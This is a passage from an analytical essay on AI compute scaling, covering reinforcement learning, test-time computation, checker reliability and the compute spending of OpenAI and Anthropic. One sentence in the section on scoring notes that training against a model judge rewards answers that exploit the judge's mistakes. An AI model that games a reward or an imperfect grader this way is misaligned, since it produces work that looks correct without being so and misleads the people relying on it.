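The Tsinghua runs lasted only 150 to 450 steps. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, a study in which a small model was trained for about 2,000 steps and reportedly developed solution strategies that the original model didn't have. Epoch AI goes further, saying that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks they previously couldn't do no matter how much compute they used to answer, including many of the long software tasks that the evaluation group METR uses.

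For long tasks, the distinction between gaining new abilities and using existing ones more reliably may not matter much. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step task about once in 70,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. Training that only made existing skills more reliable would look like a new ability, and no practical number of attempts with the old model could match it. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the model can't correct its mistakes, but it helps explain how results on short mathematics problems and on long software tasks can both be right.

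Customers also pay for reliability. A model that is right once in 400 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the correct answer. So even if the Tsinghua result holds generally, developers have good reason to buy compute for reinforcement learning.

Self-play and reinforcement learning would still depend on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied this in chess models that first learned from human play and then improved through reinforcement learning. When the models had many attempts, longer pretraining kept helping. If that is also true of language, a shortage of text would eventually make reinforcement learning less productive too.

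### Can a model set its own problems?

AlphaZero could always generate more games by playing itself, but a language model can run out of suitable problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025) tried to remove this limit by having a model invent its own problems. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The system rejects programs that fail, are unsafe, or give different results on different runs. Each valid program can supply three kinds of problem: predict the output from the input, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from example inputs and outputs. The same model tries to solve these problems, and the system checks its answers by running code.

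This has two of AlphaZero's advantages, exact rules and a definite score, and needs no human-written problems. But it starts from a pretrained model, so it still depends on human text. It also has no opponent that automatically gets stronger, so some other part of the system has to keep the problems at the right difficulty. The model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves. The problems are also all about short programs, so a model could practise on them indefinitely without learning anything about, say, contract law.

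When problems are too hard, more compute may not help. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success only about one time in 600. *CoScale-RL* (2026) initially leaves such problems out of reinforcement learning. It collects more worked solutions and fine-tunes the model on them until the model can solve the problems often enough to practise, and only then spends more compute on rollouts. Here the extra compute helps only after someone or something has supplied more data.

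### Scoring what a program can't check

Most office work has no answer key for scoring a model's output. A developer can train a second model to judge answers, as DeepSeek did for helpfulness, but the judge makes mistakes, and training against it rewards answers that exploit them. According to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), which compares ways to use a fixed compute budget, models that judge intermediate reasoning give more guidance than a single score for the final result but use more compute.

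Using a model as the judge adds a moderate amount of compute. A judge as large as the model being trained adds about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it reads, or 25% of the 8 needed to generate the rollout and train on it. If the judge also writes an evaluation as long as the rollout, the addition rises to 50%. Chips are therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to training on such work. The harder problem is finding a judge good enough that optimising for its scores improves the work.

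Ord expects narrower progress as a result. Pretraining on the web taught models about thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, whereas reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills a developer chooses to train. He recalls that DeepMind had an agent superhuman at Go that couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. If skills transfer as poorly between kinds of office work, developers will need separate training tasks for each kind.

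### Tasks as the next shortage

Such tasks often come with a training environment, a simulated workplace or piece of software where a model can act and a program can score the outcome. We can roughly estimate how many tasks a frontier developer might need by assuming a model with 100 billion active parameters, 16 rollouts per task on each pass, ten passes, and a compute budget of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half of Grok 4's estimated total.

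| Tokens per rollout | Compute per task (FLOP) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | about 200 million |
| 1 million | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | about 2 million |

At 10,000 tokens per rollout, Khatri and colleagues' 53,000 mathematics problems would use less than a thousandth of that budget. If the tasks are longer, far fewer are needed, but each is much harder to build.

At $2 per chip-hour, the compute for each of the longer tasks would cost roughly $200 to $750, depending on how efficiently the chips generate text. Building each task would be a minor expense by comparison if it cost $100. But at $3,500 each, two million tasks would cost $7 billion, which is several times the cost of the compute and, by Depue's estimate, as much as all outside data vendors now earn in a year. Long tasks therefore make it easier to use a lot of compute, but only if they are cheap enough to build or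 reuse.

Developers can also turn existing text into problems for reinforcement learning. *CoScale-RL* cites work from 2025 that converted pretraining documents into questions and answers. This could supply many short problems, though they would cover only what people have already written.

The reader who questioned Ord's explanation expects developers to spend more on tasks anyway. Compute was cheaper to expand while reinforcement learning was small, but as it gets expensive, better and more varied tasks become a better use of money. They also reduce overfitting, which may partly explain the poor returns so far. Another reader suggested that reinforcement learning might take 70% of training compute at 10²⁸ FLOP even if it were an inefficient way to improve general skills, because it can teach things that pretraining can't. At the rollout lengths in the table, that would require 28 times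 as many tasks, or about 56 million long ones or more than 5 billion short ones.

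## How much computing can be spent while a model answers?

Developers can also have a trained model use more computation to answer each question, which researchers call test-time computation. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Training Grok 4 took about 250 billion times as much, but a developer trains a model only once and needs computation for reasoning every time someone asks a question.

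### Three ways to do more work on a question

One way to spend more computing on an answer is to have the model reason for longer. Reinforcement learning trains a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, and a model that writes more steps can try other approaches and correct its mistakes.

Another way to use more computing while a model answers is to make many separate attempts and pick one. The system can return the most frequent answer or use a checker to choose. As in reinforcement learning, the checker can be a program or a second model.

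A system can also search, with the model proposing several next steps, a second model scoring them, and the system continuing from the most promising one, much as AlphaGo Zero explored moves. A team of agents is a looser version of this, in which one copy of a model divides a task, other copies work on the parts, and the first copy assembles the results.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues compared these methods on 500 high-school competition problems, using a Google model. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model got each one right in 2,048 attempts. On easy problems the model's first try was usually close, and repeatedly revising it tended to work well. Harder problems more often needed a different approach, which favoured separate attempts or search. Choosing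 the method by difficulty gave the same accuracy as picking the best of many attempts, with about a quarter of the compute, not counting the compute used to judge each problem's difficulty.

Customers who want fast answers may prefer a method that uses more compute. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that a model with 32 billion parameters needed more tokens when it took a vote among separate attempts than when it reasoned for longer. But the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster, because the attempts ran at the same time.

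### Paying for more attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and a perfect checker recognises a right answer, the chance of a solution within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At a success rate of 1%, 69 attempts give a 50% chance of a solution and 459 give 99%.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
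| 10% | 7 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 46,050 |

A problem the model solves a tenth as often takes about ten times as many attempts. Hard problems therefore take a lot of compute even with a perfect checker, but the checker makes it possible to use almost any amount of compute on them.

As a model makes more attempts, failures fall more slowly across a set of problems than on any one of them. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. But a typical test includes some problems with tiny success rates, and these eventually account for most of the remaining failures. With four problems whose success rates are 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, ten attempts at each solve 0.8 of them on average, 100 attempts solve 1.7, 1,000 solve 2.7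 and 10,000 solve 3.6. Solving each additional problem therefore takes about ten times as many attempts.

*A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites experiments by Brown and colleagues in which performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. It adds that no general law covers all methods, because results depend on the difficulty of the problems and the accuracy of the checker.

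### Bad checkers and repeated mistakes

Most checkers make mistakes. Suppose one accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer that passes. That answer is right with probability

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so more compute makes it more likely that some answer passes the checker, but doesn't make that answer more likely to be right. If the model is right 1% of the time and the checker passes 0.1% of wrong answers, the returned answer is right 91% of the time. If the checker passes 1% of wrong answers, that falls to 50%, and at 10% it falls to 9%.

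Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that on two programming benchmarks whose tests didn't cover every case, no number of attempts let a weak model match a sufficiently strong model's single attempt. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. One likely reason is that the model solves easy problems within a few attempts. Later attempts then go mostly to problems it can't solve, where any answer that passes the tests is probably wrong.

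A better model can make a given checker less reliable. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often. The stronger model may still give better results overall. For example, if it is right half the time and 5% of its wrong answers pass the check, about 95% of the answers it returns are right.

Adding judges can also make them more likely to accept a mistake when they share a blind spot. If each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a certain kind of mistake, a majority of three accepts it 65% of the time and a majority of eleven 75%. Voting among a model's answers has the same weakness. If the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, further attempts make the vote more likely to choose a wrong answer.

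Automatic grading can also accept flawed solutions to mathematics problems with known final answers. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with human grading. Both scores generally rose with more attempts, but the gap between them remained, and false positives were more common on harder tests.

Repeated attempts may also fail on the same problems. Suppose a model's 1% success rate is an average over problems it solves 2% of the time and an equal number it never solves. Then 459 attempts solve about half of the problems, rather than the 99% expected if the model had a 1% chance on every problem, and more attempts don't help. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a test on research-level mathematics, two runs of OpenAI's older model GPT-5 Pro each solved 6 of 48 problems, and together they solved 8. They would have solved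 about 11 if each run had an equal and independent chance on every problem.

### Exchanging training compute for answering compute

Compute used while a model answers can partly replace compute used to train it. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board, and varied how much they searched before each move. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until there was no search left to cut. Jones was surprised that search could replace training when it needs so much less compute. He attributes this to search having to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in every position the program might meet.

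Jones's ratio suggests how a developer might divide its budget. Let T be training compute, A the compute per answer and n the number of answers. For a fixed level of ability, A is proportional to T^(−1.18), since 15 is 10 to the power of 1.18. The total, T + n × A, is then lowest when

T = 1.18 × n × A.

So the developer should spend slightly more on training than on all its answers together, and increase both as it gains users. If a shortage of text prevents training from growing, the developer can make the model more capable only by spending more on each answer.

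Drawing on a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI, Ord (2025) writes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that giving a language model ten times as much compute to answer helps about as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. He adds that the gains often level off after a few factors of ten. At that rate, if pretraining compute normally grew fivefold a year, making up for one year without growth would take 5 to 29 times as much compute per answer. If the gains levelled off after a thousandfold increase, answering compute could replace about two to four years of pretraining growth.

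Snell and colleagues tested the exchange directly by comparing their model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters. The larger model uses 14 times as much compute for pretraining and 14 times as much for each token it writes. With the same total compute, the smaller model can therefore write

14 + 39 × (pretraining tokens ÷ answering tokens)

times as many tokens per answer, where "answering tokens" means all the tokens the larger model would write in its lifetime. If the two totals are equal, the smaller model can write 53 times as much. If the larger model would write ten times as many tokens as it was trained on, the multiple falls to 18.

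The small model often won when there were few answers to give. As the number grew, it kept its advantage on easy questions, but the larger model did better on hard ones. Extra answering compute helped very little on the hardest questions. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model, in which the advantage of answering compute over training compute requires a good judge and shrinks as the task gets harder.

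Popular chatbots probably produce well over the number of tokens at which extra computing is better spent on training than on answering. If each of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 900 trillion tokens a year, 25 times the size of Qwen3's training set.

Newer work shows how to plan training when a model will make repeated attempts at each problem. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) analysed 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 that they had trained on unusually large amounts of text for their size. They fixed the compute for training and for answering, so smaller models got more attempts. On a test of predicting missing words, the best model had 37 million parameters and solved 49.9% of the items with 27 attempts at each. The best model with the usual ratio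 of text to parameters had 455 million parameters and solved 27.3% with the two attempts that the compute allowed.

But the smaller model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or around 3,100 per parameter, compared with 9 billion tokens for the larger one. If the same ratio were best for frontier models, 400 trillion tokens would support only 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, less than Grok 4's estimated total. Planning for many attempts can thus make text run short sooner while moving spending from training to answering. The result comes from very small models, and Roberts and colleagues counted an item as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a checker that can always identify the right answer.

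A developer could also stop training early and have the model use more compute when it answers. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026), from researchers at Huawei and the University of Waterloo, reports that this can cut training compute by up to 92% without losing accuracy. Whether it reduces total compute depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a developer cut Grok 4's training compute by 92%, and each answer then needed an extra 10,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters. The extra answering compute would equal the training compute saved after 230 billion answers, which would take three months at ChatGPT's volume.

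### What $220,000 bought in mathematics

Formal mathematics comes closest to having a perfect checker. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom had chosen them as especially difficult and interesting. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. They got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

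A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. The other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, given a cost of $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate.

Astra's failed attempts actually cost more than the limit. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the test used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. At Astra's own prices, the attempts that ran out of budget cost $545 to $572. Astra also disproved a conjecture from 1931 in that run, but the disproof didn't count because it cost $405, which was over the limit.

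Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. These weren't systematic, and they don't count towards the benchmark score. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68, at a total cost of over $220,000.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
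| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7%, and those successes covered only five conjectures. If every attempt had a 7% chance of success, Astra would have solved about 13 conjectures at least once. Most of the extra money went on problems where its chance was probably much lower than 7%.

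Those problems may still have been solvable. With about three attempts at each, a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would nearly always fail every time. At $550 an attempt, the 69 attempts needed for an even chance would cost about $38,000 per problem. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. Without knowing what OpenAI spent, it's impossible to say how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from a better model.

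Checking the proofs adds more work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a result that nobody had yet written in Lean. In some of the failed attempts, the AI may have found the right idea, but the money ran out before the proof was written in Lean.

Reports of single successes tend to make answers look cheaper than they are. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten major open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz called it a fantastic result for $2,000, but noted that that price excludes failed attempts and part of the cost of developing the model. Failed attempts account for most of the $220,000 above.

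Even so, using AI to work on mathematics problems takes little hardware. Making 69 attempts at each of the 652 Erdős problems that were unsolved in August would cost about $25 million, or 0.05% of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. Test-time computation can keep hardware spending rising only if very many customers pay for it.

### A bill for every answer

Ord argues that selling access to a language model used to resemble selling software, because the developer paid a large sum to create the model and comparatively little to serve each additional customer. When a model's ability depends on how much compute it uses to answer, costs rise with every customer and every question. If each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many customers at once.

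Using compute to answer questions can help a developer fund more chips because customers can pay for answers immediately, while a training run may take a year to pay off or never do so. The developer can also use a thousand times as much compute on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question, and charge more for it. Ord notes that OpenAI charged ten times more for access to the version of its models that used the most answering compute. A larger model, by contrast, costs more to run on every question, including easy ones.

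Generating 10,000 tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters would cost about 4 cents, assuming $2 per chip-hour and the generation speed that Niklaus and colleagues achieved with a small model. Doing this for every ChatGPT prompt would cost $34 billion a year, two-thirds of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. With 100,000 tokens per prompt, it would cost $340 billion. But few people would pay 40 cents for help with an email, and most prompts don't need that much reasoning.

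Agents can use more computing because they don't wait for a person to type. In a report listed under *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models. If 100 million agents ran around the clock and customers paid $1 an hour for each, they would bring in almost $900 billion a year. Agents could clearly use the chips, but it is much less certain that customers have that much work worth paying for. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that if current trends continue, demand from agents that handle long documents and histories will probably soon exceed supply. Prices for the best models would then rise, and everyday users would move to smaller ones.

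### Do better answers cost ever more?

Ord doubts that customers can keep paying. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), he starts from METR's measure of ability, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. He estimates that over seven years, models grew about 4,000-fold and the tokens they used per task about 100,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 400-million-fold increase in compute per task, or 17-fold growth a year. The real figure is probably lower, since sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token.

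Ord then asked what an agent costs for each hour of human work it replaces. METR had published a chart of time horizon against money spent for several models. On each curve, task length at first grew faster than spending, but beyond a certain point extra spending added less and less. At the cheapest point on its curve, each model cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near the limits of their ability, the models cost far more:

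| Model | Task length | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | about $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 |

The models that could do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concludes that rising spending on answers explains part of METR's trend, and that practical uses will fall further and further behind that trend. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covered only a few models, and METR's estimates of the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models may have been several times too high.

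Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a rising cost per task isn't a problem in itself. An eight-hour task also takes a person eight times as long as a one-hour task, so an agent whose cost rises in the same proportion remains just as competitive. It becomes less competitive when its compute cost rises faster than the human cost. In the post's illustrative example for work that is easy to check, doubling the task length takes eight times the compute, so going from an eight-hour task to a 40-hour one takes 125 times the compute for five times the work. Redwood Research suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from models that could do longer tasks at the same share of human cost. The post illustrates this judgement with invented data.

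In February 2026, Epoch AI replied to Ord that high costs don't last. It estimated very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI attributes such declines to smaller models trained on larger ones' output, more concise reasoning, better software and cheaper chips. If costs fell tenfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

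Epoch AI also cautions that models may need some minimum size to work well as agents, and that small models trained on a larger one's output tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that although the price of a given benchmark score had dropped very fast, much of the progress on benchmarks had required more expensive models.

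Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, because Ord is writing about the best new models and Epoch AI about abilities that already exist. If prices fall at Epoch AI's rate, o3's $350 an hour would drop below the engineer's $120 in six to eight months. A task that first cost 100 times as much with AI as with a person would take two to three years to reach the person's cost. So Ord's argument mostly implies a delay, unless the costs of new abilities rise much faster than the costs of old ones fall.

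Falling costs can raise or reduce spending on hardware. Each year, the same work costs a fifth to a tenth of what it did the year before, so total spending on answers rises only if people buy many times more work or move to harder tasks. One reader in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* cited OpenAI's argument that they will, because better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. This argument is plausible while revenue is growing quickly, but it assumes customers value longer tasks enough to pay for them.

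### Working without new text

A model can reason for longer or try again at test time without new human text for each answer. It uses only what it has already learned, so pretraining and reinforcement learning still have to come first.

Extra reasoning can't supply a missing fact. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics problems because the model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and the difficulty was in drawing conclusions from it. A model can't reliably produce a company's unpublished sales figures, however many times it tries. An agent with access to the figures can use compute to find and read them, but only if someone has recorded them.

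Ord expects the largest gains in work that people find slow and methodical, especially when a program can check the result. Proofs and some kinds of programming fit this description. It is harder to tell which of 100 attempts at an essay or a business plan is best, so a customer has less reason to pay for them. When a model answers a question correctly at the first attempt, as it does with many everyday requests, extra compute only makes the answer slower and more expensive.

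## Where has the money gone so far?

Synthetic data, reinforcement learning and longer answers could all use a great deal of hardware, but developers disclose how much they spend much more readily than what they spend it on. The largest training runs, developers' total compute bills and the industry's capital expenditure have grown at different rates since 2024.

### The largest training runs

In October 2026, the *New York Times* published estimates of the compute OpenAI had used to train five of its models. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), an Italian translation of the article, gives these figures:

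| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10²¹ | about 300 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | about 500 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | nearly 50 |

The figures are estimates because the big developers don't disclose how they train their models. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) traces them to Epoch AI, so they don't independently confirm Epoch AI's other numbers.

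Astra's total compute is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. It is nearly 50 times the figure for GPT-4, which came out three and a half years earlier, so the compute used for OpenAI's largest models has grown about threefold a year. If it had grown fivefold a year, as it has for frontier models in general, it would have reached 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by now. Starting from Astra, training runs would reach the ceiling of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in early 2029 at fivefold growth and in the spring of 2030 at threefold growth. Both dates are based on counting all of Astra's compute as pretraining, although OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets" on reinforcement learning as well.

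The table omits the models that broke the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to match the growth in compute between earlier generations, according to an October 2025 article in Transformer, a publication about AI. OpenAI didn't approach that level until Astra, a year later.

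A shortage of text could have caused the break. In late 2024, news reports claimed that larger pretraining runs no longer brought developers enough improvement, and GPT-4.5 then disappointed many people. But Transformer offers two explanations unrelated to text. The first is that OpenAI had too few chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the company had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. OpenAI needed those chips for its users and its experiments. The second is that expanding reinforcement learning offered similar gains, for a time, at a small fraction of the cost. OpenAI later returned to a much larger run, which fits these explanations better than a shortage of text that was already severe in early 2025.

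The episode also shows that a developer can spend more on research while its main training run shrinks. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. However, this pattern lasted only a year, and some of the money may have gone on experiments to prepare for the next big run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a developer needs such experiments to be sure of its methods before committing to a large run.

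### What Astra's training cost

Greg Brockman called Astra OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the cost at between $500 million and $1 billion, assuming 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. Infobae gives no source for the duration or the price, but the duration is consistent with the compute estimate. To do 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, each chip would have had to run at about 40% to 50% of the peak speed Nvidia specifies for 16-bit arithmetic, which is plausible for training.

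Compute has grown much faster than chip-hours. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days. On those figures, Astra used roughly four to five times as many chip-hours as GPT-4 but nearly 50 times the compute, because each new chip did about eleven times as much work per hour.

If the price per chip-hour had stayed constant, the cost of training would have risen only about 1.5-fold a year between GPT-4 and Astra. The true rate is higher because the newer chips cost more to rent. But Epoch AI found that training costs for 45 frontier models up to 2024 rose 2.4-fold a year. To match that rate, OpenAI would have had to pay about five times as much per chip-hour for Astra as for GPT-4, so the cost of its flagship runs has probably grown more slowly.

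OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Even if the final training run of its flagship model cost $1 billion, that would be only 2% of the total. OpenAI also trained other models that year, but that final run accounts for very little of the increase in its compute spending.

### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic has given the most detailed accounts of any frontier developer. On 26 October 2026 it published its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public, and it amended the document twice in November. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* combines figures from the original filing with its own estimates:

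| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4-fold |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |
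| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |

Serving paying customers took at most 44% of the compute bill in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. R&D compute, which covers training, research and internal use, rose from at least 52% to at least 66%.

On these figures, R&D accounts for 71% of the increase in the total. The R&D figures are minimums, so actual R&D spending in 2025 could have been higher and its growth smaller. But even if Anthropic had used all of its 2025 compute for R&D, R&D would still account for at least $3.6 billion of the $6.6 billion increase, which is more than half.

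Anthropic manages its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides it, so outsiders can't tell which kind of R&D it was. Pretraining may have grown a lot or hardly at all. Some of the R&D compute also goes to running Claude for Anthropic's own staff. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. When an Anthropic engineer asks Claude to write a program, the chips do the same work as they would for a customer, but the cost counts as R&D.

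Anthropic's compute spending rose even faster after June. According to Financial Express, its compute expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year earlier. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, including about $9.8 billion in the third quarter. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first.

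| Quarter of 2026 | Compute | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.3 billion | $4.7 billion | $1.4 |
| Second | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $2.1 |
| Third | $9.8 billion | $17.0 billion | $1.7 |

Higher prices explain part of the jump in the third quarter. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that Anthropic secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, at a significantly higher cost than under its multi-year contracts. Its compute therefore grew less than its spending. Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had, so its spending has depended on supply as well as its own demand.

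These accounts give some support to the premise that extra compute is worth its cost. In early 2025, Anthropic earned only $0.40 for each dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned about $2.10 and made an operating profit of $974 million, but in the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million. The ratio somewhat overstates how well the company is doing, because most of the R&D compute it buys now is for models that haven't earned anything yet, while its current revenue comes from models that were cheaper to develop.

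### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic has also signed contracts for far more compute than it now uses. Press reports over six weeks have given totals from $518 billion to $900.9 billion, and most of the difference comes from what each total includes.

The lowest figure comes from Reuters, which saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that this figure is the minimum Anthropic expected to spend over a decade, about 80% of it under contracts that Anthropic can't cancel or must pay for even if it doesn't use the capacity. The S-1 of 26 October left the total blank, so journalists added up the deals it named. Anthropic supplied its own total in the November amendments. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026)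 describes the second of these amendments.

| Total | Reported by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, September | Expected spending over a decade, from a confidential draft |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, October | $417 billion in deals starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion for capacity from 2028 to 2031 |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware, October | All the deals named in the S-1, including upper limits, estimates and contracts Anthropic can cancel |
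| $895.4 billion | Financial Express, early November | Anthropic's total for purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Observer, 10 November | The same total, updated |

Only the last two totals are directly comparable, and they differ by less than 1%. The minimum that Anthropic must pay under its purchase contracts, excluding equipment leases, is a better measure of growth over time. According to Tom's Hardware, this minimum rose nearly fivefold, from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026.

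EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the total is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. That averages about $106 billion a year until 2030 and $30 billion a year afterwards, compared with an annual rate of about $39 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The commitments therefore imply that Anthropic's spending will keep rising for several years. The lower figure is a poor guide to spending in the 2030s, because Anthropic has plenty of time to sign more contracts.

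Some of Anthropic's contracts are much firmer than others. It has to pay Amazon at least $110 billion and Google at least $114.5 billion, regardless of how much capacity it uses. A deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, is worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice after the first few months of 2027, so Anthropic could then cut that spending quickly if its plans changed. At full delivery, the deal costs about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill for the third quarter.

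Dario Amodei, quoted in EconoTimes, said Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will produce. He said the company plans around a slow-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. Its commitments are therefore a little more informative than an optimistic forecast would be, though Anthropic could still be wrong about the 10th percentile.

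### OpenAI's compute bill

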